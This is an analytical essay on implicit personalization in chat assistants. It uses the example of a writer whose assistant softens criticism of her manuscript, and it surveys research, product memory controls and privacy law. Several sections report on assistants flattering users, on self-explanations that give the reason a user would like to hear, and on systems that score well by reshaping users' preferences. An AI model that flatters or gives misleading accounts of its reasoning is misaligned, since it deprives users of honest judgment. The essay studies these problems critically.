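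Users can also change their settings, and this objection is strong for those who know about them. In *Biased or Personalized?*, 14 participants reviewed the memories ChatGPT had saved about them, and some said they might be more selective about what they shared. But Zhang, Ma and colleagues interviewed one person who had turned memory on and never opened the page for managing it.

It can also be hard to predict what a system will save. When Karadal and Keküllüoğlu tried to get their personas' views into ChatGPT's memory, repeating the statements up to ten times had no effect. ChatGPT did save a view on abortion after eight messages of discussion, and it then saved a bare statement about diversity programs immediately. A user can correct such notes only after they are saved, and only if she thinks to look. A setting lets Maya decide once she knows she has a choice.

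### Whether later contentment settles the matter

Many people are content once they find out. When Eslami and colleagues contacted their participants again two to six months later, most were about as satisfied with Facebook as they had been before learning about the algorithm. In the DeepMind trial, people with personalized chatbots reported no more regret about what they had shared than people with the ordinary one. But they answered before the researchers told them which chatbot they had been using, so their answers don't show that they approved of the personalization.

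The system may also help produce a user's contentment. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discussed adaptive preferences, which people unconsciously adjust to what they can get, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. If Maya's assistant never criticizes her, she may come to feel that criticism isn't worth having. Her satisfaction would then be a poor justification for the assistant's style, because that style helped produce it.

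*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, a 2024 paper by Micah Carroll and colleagues, analyzes the problem mathematically. Training methods usually treat a person's preferences as fixed, but a system that can change them may score well by making people easier to please. In an invented example, Maya would now give a blunt assistant 10 points and a warm one 6, but after six months of warm replies she would give the blunt one 4 and the warm one 9. The assistant should be blunt according to her present preferences and warm according to her later ones, and the ratings it collects over those months will increasingly favor warmth.

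Letting her original preferences decide would discount everything she learned in those six months. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining what a system should aim for when preferences can change. All of them either allowed influence that people wouldn't want or were too cautious.

This reply to the objection shows only that Maya's contentment, taken alone, can't establish that the company was entitled to decide for her. It doesn't show that the assistant has changed her preferences, since she may have enjoyed warm comments from the start, or that such a change would be bad. Elster distinguished adaptive preferences from those that people form by learning and experience, and a writer who has tried harsh criticism may have learned that it stops her from writing. A blunt assistant would also shape Maya's tastes, perhaps by hardening her to criticism, so the possibility of influence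 gives no reason to prefer one style over the other.

Her later approval would mean more if she gave it after learning what the assistant had inferred and seeing both versions of a reply. A company could also compare volunteers who had used a warm assistant for six months with others who had used a blunt one. If volunteers in each group preferred the style they were used to, their contentment would mostly reflect habit. If both groups preferred warmth, habit would be a much less likely explanation.

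### Three questions for judging implicit personalization

Jin, Heil and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Personalization in Language Models*, propose a way to judge individual cases. They use the term for a model that infers a user's background from how she phrases a request and tailors its answer to fit. If someone asks "What color is a football?", for example, the American spelling suggests that the answer is brown. In their notation, *B* is the background and *Y* the answer, and the model personalizes implicitly if there are two backgrounds, *b₀* and *b₁*, for which

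*P(Y | do(B = b₀)) ≠ P(Y | do(B = b₁))*

Here *do* means setting the background while leaving everything else unchanged. In other words, changing only who the user seems to be changes how likely each answer is. Nobody can yet set a model's belief about the user directly, so the researchers rewrite each question in a different style, keep its meaning, and compare the answers.

The formula says nothing about whether the personalization is acceptable. For that, Jin and colleagues pose three questions, each drawn from a school of moral philosophy:

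- From consequentialism, which judges acts by their results: does the personalized answer do more good than the ordinary one, for whom, and over what period?
- From deontology, which judges acts by duties and rules: does using this background information break a law, such as one on privacy or discrimination?
- From contractualism, which looks for principles that people could agree on: would people accept the practice after public discussion, and are users adequately informed about it and asked for consent?

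The paper's three test cases get different verdicts. Adapting to American or British English is good for the user, and all seven models tested did it. Writing worse essays for people who use African American English or speak English as a second language would be wrong. The paper reports a disparity for only one model, although its p-values for several others, including GPT-4, also fall below its significance threshold. The last case is mixed, because an answer that suits a user's false belief may please her at the time but still do harm by spreading a falsehood. When a user stated a false belief before asking an unrelated question, GPT-4's accuracy fell by about 7 points, from 88.7 percent.

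Maya's case is mixed as well. Softer comments please her today but may keep her from getting an agent next month, so whether the consequences are good for her depends on the period considered. Using her ratings to choose a tone may well be legal, although some laws require informing users. People would probably agree to let an assistant phrase things kindly without asking. It is much harder to imagine them agreeing to let it hide its opinion of a manuscript from the person who asked for it.

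The framework has no rule for when the answers to its questions conflict, as they would if a secret inference improved the responses everyone received. Jin and colleagues recommend discussing each application separately and developing guidelines for the whole field. Their question about duties is also narrow, because an act can be legal and still wrong someone, as reading another person's diary often does. Their question about consent is whether users know that implicit personalization exists, but Maya could know that and still have no idea that her assistant had an objection to her first twelve pages.

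## Telling users what was inferred and letting them change it

Maya can't object to an inference she doesn't know about. The company could mention personalization when she signs up, list its inferences in her settings, attach a note to each answer an inference affects, or ask her to confirm an inference before using it.

### Four forms of disclosure

| Form | What Maya learns | What it costs her |
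|---|---|---|
| General notice | Personalization exists and is on | A few seconds, once |
| Profile page | What the system has recorded, if the page is complete | Finding the page, reading it and checking it again later |
| Note on an answer | Which record influenced this answer | A small distraction each time |
| Request to confirm | What the system is about to assume, while she can still refuse | An interruption and a decision |

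Maya would see a note on the answer just as she is deciding whether to believe it. She would learn nothing about her chapter from a general notice. She might learn something from a profile page, but she would look there only if she already suspected a problem. The note should link to a version of the answer that ignores the record.

Asking the user to confirm an inferred preference gives them the most control but takes the most effort. For a preference about emoji, listing it on the profile page is enough.

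A company can also warn users before it infers anything. Dash and colleagues built a tool called Attribution Shield, which predicts what ChatGPT might infer from a message and suggests a rewording that reveals less. Over 94 percent of the reworded messages prevented the inference while keeping the meaning, according to an automatic measure of similarity. This could help someone who doesn't want to reveal an illness, but it wouldn't help Maya, because a thumbs-up can't be reworded.

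### A notice for Maya

A notice about her drafts could read:

> You seem to like warm comments on your drafts. We guessed this because you gave a thumbs-up to 10 of 100 warm replies. You haven't told us so, and we haven't shown you a blunter reply. Our guess makes comments gentler and may make problems sound smaller than they are.
>
> [See a blunter version] [Change how we review drafts] [Stop guessing]

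Maya can see from this how little evidence there is, and the first button lets her compare two replies instead of relying on the company's description of them.

The notice's sentence about the profile's effect is the hardest to write, because the company has to know that it is true. Paired tests must show that the profile changes only the tone before the notice can promise that the assistant will still point out problems. If the tests show that the profile softens verdicts, the company should fix the assistant, since a warning wouldn't excuse telling Maya that a weak chapter is nearly ready.

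The notice should appear the first time she shares a draft after the system saves the inference, and perhaps again when she asks whether something is ready to send. If it appeared on every draft, she would soon stop reading it.

### ChatGPT's memory summary and Sources

ChatGPT has both a profile page and notes on answers. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes the profile page, called the memory summary, as a high-level view of what the assistant may use to personalize responses. The summary can omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for it, or from sources ChatGPT doesn't display individually. So Maya could read the whole page, find nothing about warm comments, and still get them because of something ChatGPT remembers.

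A display called Sources may appear below an answer that uses personal context. It can list past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files or emails, and the user can sometimes mark one as not relevant. OpenAI warns that the display may not show every factor that shaped a response. Maya probably won't find her thumbs ratings there, because OpenAI doesn't list them among the things memory can draw on. She probably won't find flattery that the model learned in training either, because that isn't a memory.

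If she finds a wrong inference in the summary, she can type a correction or select "Don't mention this again". The second option reduces future references to the information but does not delete the source. It also seems poorly suited to correcting style preferences, because an assistant can soften its criticism without mentioning that she likes soft criticism. Typing "I want blunt comments on my drafts" would be clearer.

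Deleting the information takes more work. Maya would have to remove the saved memory and the chat where she first shared it, then check the summary, her other chats, her files and any connected apps. Deleting the chat alone doesn't necessarily delete a memory made from it. If she turns memory off and later back on, ChatGPT may create new memories from the chats still in her history.

She can get something close to an unpersonalized second opinion by starting a temporary chat, selecting "Unpersonalized" and sharing the same chapter. She has to select this before the conversation begins. Answers also vary by chance, so she would learn more from two or three attempts each with and without personalization than from one of each.

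Some users found the older list of saved memories easier to check. In the OpenAI forum thread *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, Deltarune complained that an automatic summary loses details and exceptions. Another user, who had stored preferences about tone and framing as separate memories, reported more "affirmation-heavy, overly agreeable" answers since the change to summaries. A staff member replied that the summary was not intended to replace saved memories, and users can switch back to the list where the option is available. We can't tell from one user's impression whether the summary caused the flattery, because the model may have changed too. But deleting one wrong line from a list is easier than working out which part of a summary is making the assistant agree with you.

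### Controls in Claude and Gemini

Anthropic has moved in the opposite direction. Claude's older memory, which a small number of organizations still use, writes a summary of a user's chats every 24 hours. The newer version, announced in August 2026 in Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, saves separate topics during the conversation. Users can read, edit or delete each topic, and Anthropic says the list contains everything Claude remembers. Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* lists communication preferences among the things Claude may save, so an inference about how Maya likes feedback could appear there.

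Even with a complete list, she couldn't tell which topics influenced today's comments. Claude cites the past chats it has searched, but the help page doesn't describe a similar label for remembered topics. As with ChatGPT, deleting a conversation doesn't delete the memories made from it. To get an answer without memory, she has to start a new chat and turn memory off before sending the first message.

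By default, Claude doesn't save memories about sensitive subjects such as health or religion. If a user allows these memories, Claude shows a notice each time it saves one. Anthropic doesn't list candor among these subjects, but a builder could use the same mechanism for it.

Gemini offers the most convenient way to compare answers with and without personalization. Users could select "Try without personalization" to regenerate a personalized answer, according to Google's help page as of March 2026. Maya could do this with the comments she has just read, without copying the chapter into another chat. Turning personalization off partway through a chat is less reliable, because Gemini can still use the earlier messages as context.

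Gemini can also label an answer with "Your saved info", though Google warns that this label is sometimes wrong. Google promised in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* that Gemini would "try to reference or explain" what it had used from connected apps, and that users could ask for more detail if it didn't. To remove something Gemini learned from an app, users have to delete the chats containing it and disconnect the app.

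| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label on an answer | Sources, possibly incomplete | Citations for past chats it searched | Saved-info label, sometimes wrong |
| Getting an answer without personalization | Unpersonalized temporary chat | New chat with memory off | "Try without personalization" |
| What an incomplete deletion can leave | Memories from a deleted chat | Memories from a deleted chat | App information in old chats |

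These settings can also expand in scope after the user chooses them. By June 2026, Gemini's voice mode could use memories of past chats under the permissions users had already set for text, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini Live can now access your past chats Memory, Connected Apps info* (2026).

### Why the assistant's own explanation may be wrong

Maya could ask, "Why were you so nice about this chapter?" The assistant might say that she likes encouragement, or that the shipwreck scene deserved it. Either explanation could be plausible without being faithful, that is, without reflecting what produced the answer. A language model writes an explanation the same way it writes other text, and it can do so without consulting a record of its earlier computation.

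*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, calls such explanations "questionably faithful". It notes that a model may give a misleading reason because of sycophancy, and that the model can explain the same answer differently when asked again. An assistant that flatters Maya may therefore also tell her the reason she would like to hear instead of the real one.

The wording of a question or a task can also change what a model reports. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026), models reported how unpleasant a task was while they used software tools. Their reports changed when a tool's description suggested relief, even though the state of the task stayed the same. By analogy, a model might answer yes to both "Are you flattering me?" and "Was that your honest opinion?"

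There is also evidence that a model's explanations contain real information about its behavior. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether they helped other models predict what the model would do. The explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and for the best models they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. But an explanation can describe a model's general habits correctly and still be wrong about a particular answer.

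Maya should treat the assistant's explanation as a guess and test it by getting comments without the profile. The company has somewhat better evidence because it can log which memories the system gave the model, so a note such as "This answer had access to your feedback preferences" is fairly reliable. Measuring how much those preferences affected the answer still requires comparing it with one written without them.

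### TalkTuner and the model's picture of the user

Another approach is to look inside the model instead of asking it. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces TalkTuner, a chat window with a panel showing what the model seemed to have inferred about the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The panel updated as the conversation went on, and users could change what it showed.

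The researchers used LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model whose internal activity they could read. They had language models write thousands of conversations by invented users with known traits, then trained linear probes to recognize the traits from that activity. A probe is a simple formula:

*p = σ(x · θ)*

Here *x* is a list of 5,120 numbers describing the model's internal state, *θ* is a list of learned weights, and *σ* turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. If *p* is high for "college education", the panel shows that as the model's likely estimate. On conversations not used in training, the probes were right 94 to 98 percent of the time.

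To change the estimate, TalkTuner pushes the model's internal state in a chosen direction:

*x′ = x + Nv*

In this formula, *v* is the direction for a trait and *N* is the strength of the push. For each trait, the researchers asked 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, and pushed the model in opposite directions. GPT-4 correctly matched the answers to their settings 93 to 100 percent of the time. In one case, the model first suggested direct and connecting flights to Hawaii. When the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it responded that there were no direct flights.

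Nineteen people then used the system to plan a party outfit, a trip and an exercise program. They tried an ordinary chat window, one with the panel, and one where they could also change the panel's estimates. After six turns, the estimates of age, gender and education were right 78 percent of the time on average. Across all turns, they were right more often for men (70.4 percent) than for women (58.6 percent).

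Nearly half the participants noticed biased answers, including changes in tone and content. One asked for a ten-day itinerary and, after lowering the status setting, got an eight-day one. A woman found she got better answers when she set her gender to male, and said this made her sad. Five people were uncomfortable seeing the inferences, but participants generally wanted the panel, rating their wish to see it at 6.11 out of 7.

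The study was small, and most participants came from science or technology. The four traits were demographic, so the study doesn't show whether users could correct an inference about how much candor they want. Ten participants connected their trust in the chatbot with the accuracy of its inferences about them. This suggests a risk that users will trust a chatbot's assessments because it has inferred their traits correctly, even when those assessments aren't honest.

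Later work by Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, comes closer to response style. They asked models what they assumed about people who wanted advice on personal problems, and "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the responses. They also trained probes on scores for such assumptions and used the probes to make the models less sycophantic. This suggests that the assumptions affect the models' answers and don't appear only when the models are asked for them.

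A panel could show Maya the estimate "wants validation" and let her lower it. But the estimates may be poor. When people chose among a model's first, fifth and tenth guesses about a user, they picked the first more than 40 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance, and the difference was statistically significant for only two models. Changing an estimate can also backfire. Making a model assume the user wanted objectivity increased sycophancy, although the researchers had expected it to decrease.

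In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) showed users the model's own tendencies, including empathy, toxicity and sycophancy, rather than the model's picture of the user. The 246 participants each had two ten-minute conversations with a chatbot. During the second, some saw a chart that updated after each message, some saw a fixed chart and some saw none. Participants who saw a chart judged the chatbot's traits more accurately than those who saw none, by about a third of a standard deviation, and the updating chart worked better than the fixed one.

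However, accuracy was measured against the scores behind the chart, so participants may have done better partly by remembering what they had seen. Messages written to provoke sycophancy also raised an ordinary assistant's sycophancy score by only 0.06 on average, while messages written to provoke empathy raised its empathy score by 0.66. A user watching for flattery might see almost no change, and couldn't tell whether the model had stayed honest or the measure had failed to detect flattery.

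### What the law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to obtain the personal data that a company holds about them. Dash and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify ChatGPT memories that users had obtained this way, and it labeled 28 percent of them as containing personal data. The share that legally counts as personal data may well be higher, because the GDPR's definition covers any information relating to an identifiable person, and each memory is tied to someone's account.

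A stored note that Maya likes warm comments is therefore very likely personal data. The GDPR's definition of profiling also covers automated analysis or prediction of someone's preferences. In Nowak (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's exam paper were the candidate's personal data, so a company can't exclude a note from that category merely because it is an opinion.

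The right to correct inaccurate data is harder to apply to an inference than to a record of what a user did. A company may correctly record that a user gave ten thumbs-ups but wrongly infer that the user wants gentle criticism. If the inference is worded as "may like warm comments," the company could argue that it is accurate because it only claims a possibility. It is also unclear how these rights apply to an estimate that exists only briefly inside a model and is never saved.

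The GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions, including profiling, at least when those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. A loan refusal clearly qualifies, but choosing a friendly tone almost certainly doesn't. Withholding criticism of a manuscript would be a novel case. The general duties to process personal data fairly and openly apply even when the effects aren't significant. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the definition of personal data and the right of access, so a builder would need to check the text in force.

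The California Consumer Privacy Act, which applies to businesses above certain thresholds, explicitly counts an inference as personal information if a business draws it from other personal information to create a profile of someone's preferences, behavior or attitudes. In a 2022 opinion, the state's attorney general concluded that people's right to know covers inferences a business generates itself, though the business doesn't have to reveal trade secrets such as its algorithm.

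Users in California can ask a business to correct inaccurate information about them. The right to delete is narrower because it covers information the business collected from the consumer, and a company might argue that it produced an inference rather than collected it. A 2024 amendment added that personal information can exist in AI systems that can output it. State regulations also set duties for automated decisions about matters such as lending, housing, jobs and health care, but they don't list response style.

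Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned some AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting a person's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

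Maya's case meets some of these conditions better than others. Softened criticism could lead her to send a chapter she would otherwise have held back. But one rejection from an agent may not be significant harm, and a company could say that it never set out to manipulate her. According to the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, the provider need not intend the harm. It is still unclear whether a habit learned from ratings counts as "purposefully" manipulative. An assistant that learned to reassure a user about stopping her medication would be a stronger case.

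None of these laws clearly requires the notice drafted for Maya. The access rules come closest, but they mostly help people who already know enough to ask.

### Whether disclosure works

Disclosure can correct an error only if users see the inference, recognize that it is wrong and change it, and the system then behaves differently. Even an excellent profile page can therefore fix very few errors if few people open it. In an invented example, 20 percent of users with a wrong inference open the page, half of those recognize the error, half of those correct it, and the correction works 80 percent of the time. The page would fix 4 percent of the errors. If the company instead asked everyone to confirm the inference, 60 percent answered, 80 percent of the answers were right and the system again followed 80 percent of them, it would fix about 38 percent.

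None of the studies here measured how many users of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini open these pages. Few users seem to manage memory through the chat, since only 25 of the 80 people in Dash and colleagues' study had ever explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember, change or forget something. More may have used the settings page, which the study didn't track.

People often respond well to seeing what was inferred about them. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, built a tool that made inferences from people's exported ChatGPT histories and linked each one to the messages it was based on. In one example, a user asks for help with a sick-leave note, and the tool infers with 78 percent confidence that she may feel work pressure while ill. Eighteen regular users reviewed 215 inferences about themselves. They were generally more curious than distressed, though most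 found at least one inference uncomfortable.

Some participants wanted to correct or remove a wrong inference. Others accepted an accurate one but wanted to limit who could use it, and were warier of advertisers and outside apps than of the company running the chatbot. A delete button alone would serve the second group badly. Maya might likewise want the assistant to remember that she likes kindness, but to ignore this when she asks whether a chapter is ready. The study shows how people react when researchers present inferences to them, but it provides little evidence about whether people would look for the inferences unprompted.

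When Zhang and colleagues interviewed users about chatbot memory, some asked for a warning when memories conflict and a timer that deletes old ones. A timer would suit a preference that Maya formed while writing a first draft.

The main argument against frequent notices is that people stop reading them. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tracked visitors to online software stores and found that only one or two shoppers in every thousand opened the license agreement. A user who gets 20 labeled replies a day will see about 600 labels a month, and the one that matters will look like the rest.

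But people don't ignore every warning. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt examined more than 25 million browser warnings. Users clicked past fewer than a quarter of the warnings about malware and phishing, but about 70 percent of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections. One plausible reason is that the connection warnings often appeared on harmless sites. A company should therefore save its notices for inferences that could change a verdict, and leave the rest on the profile page.

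None of these studies followed users' corrections in a commercial assistant over time to see whether they changed later answers, though this is the easiest part for a company to test. Corrections may not always work, since the models in Li and colleagues' memory experiment sometimes failed to follow even the right setting, and a corrected profile can't undo flattery learned in training.

The company could test the edit box by running the same drafts with Maya's old record, her corrected record and no record, then repeating the test a month later. If the old and corrected records produce the same comments, the edit box has no effect. If the correction works at first and then fades, the system has probably relearned the old inference, since Maya will presumably keep giving warm replies a thumbs-up. To prevent this, the system should record her correction as an explicit choice.
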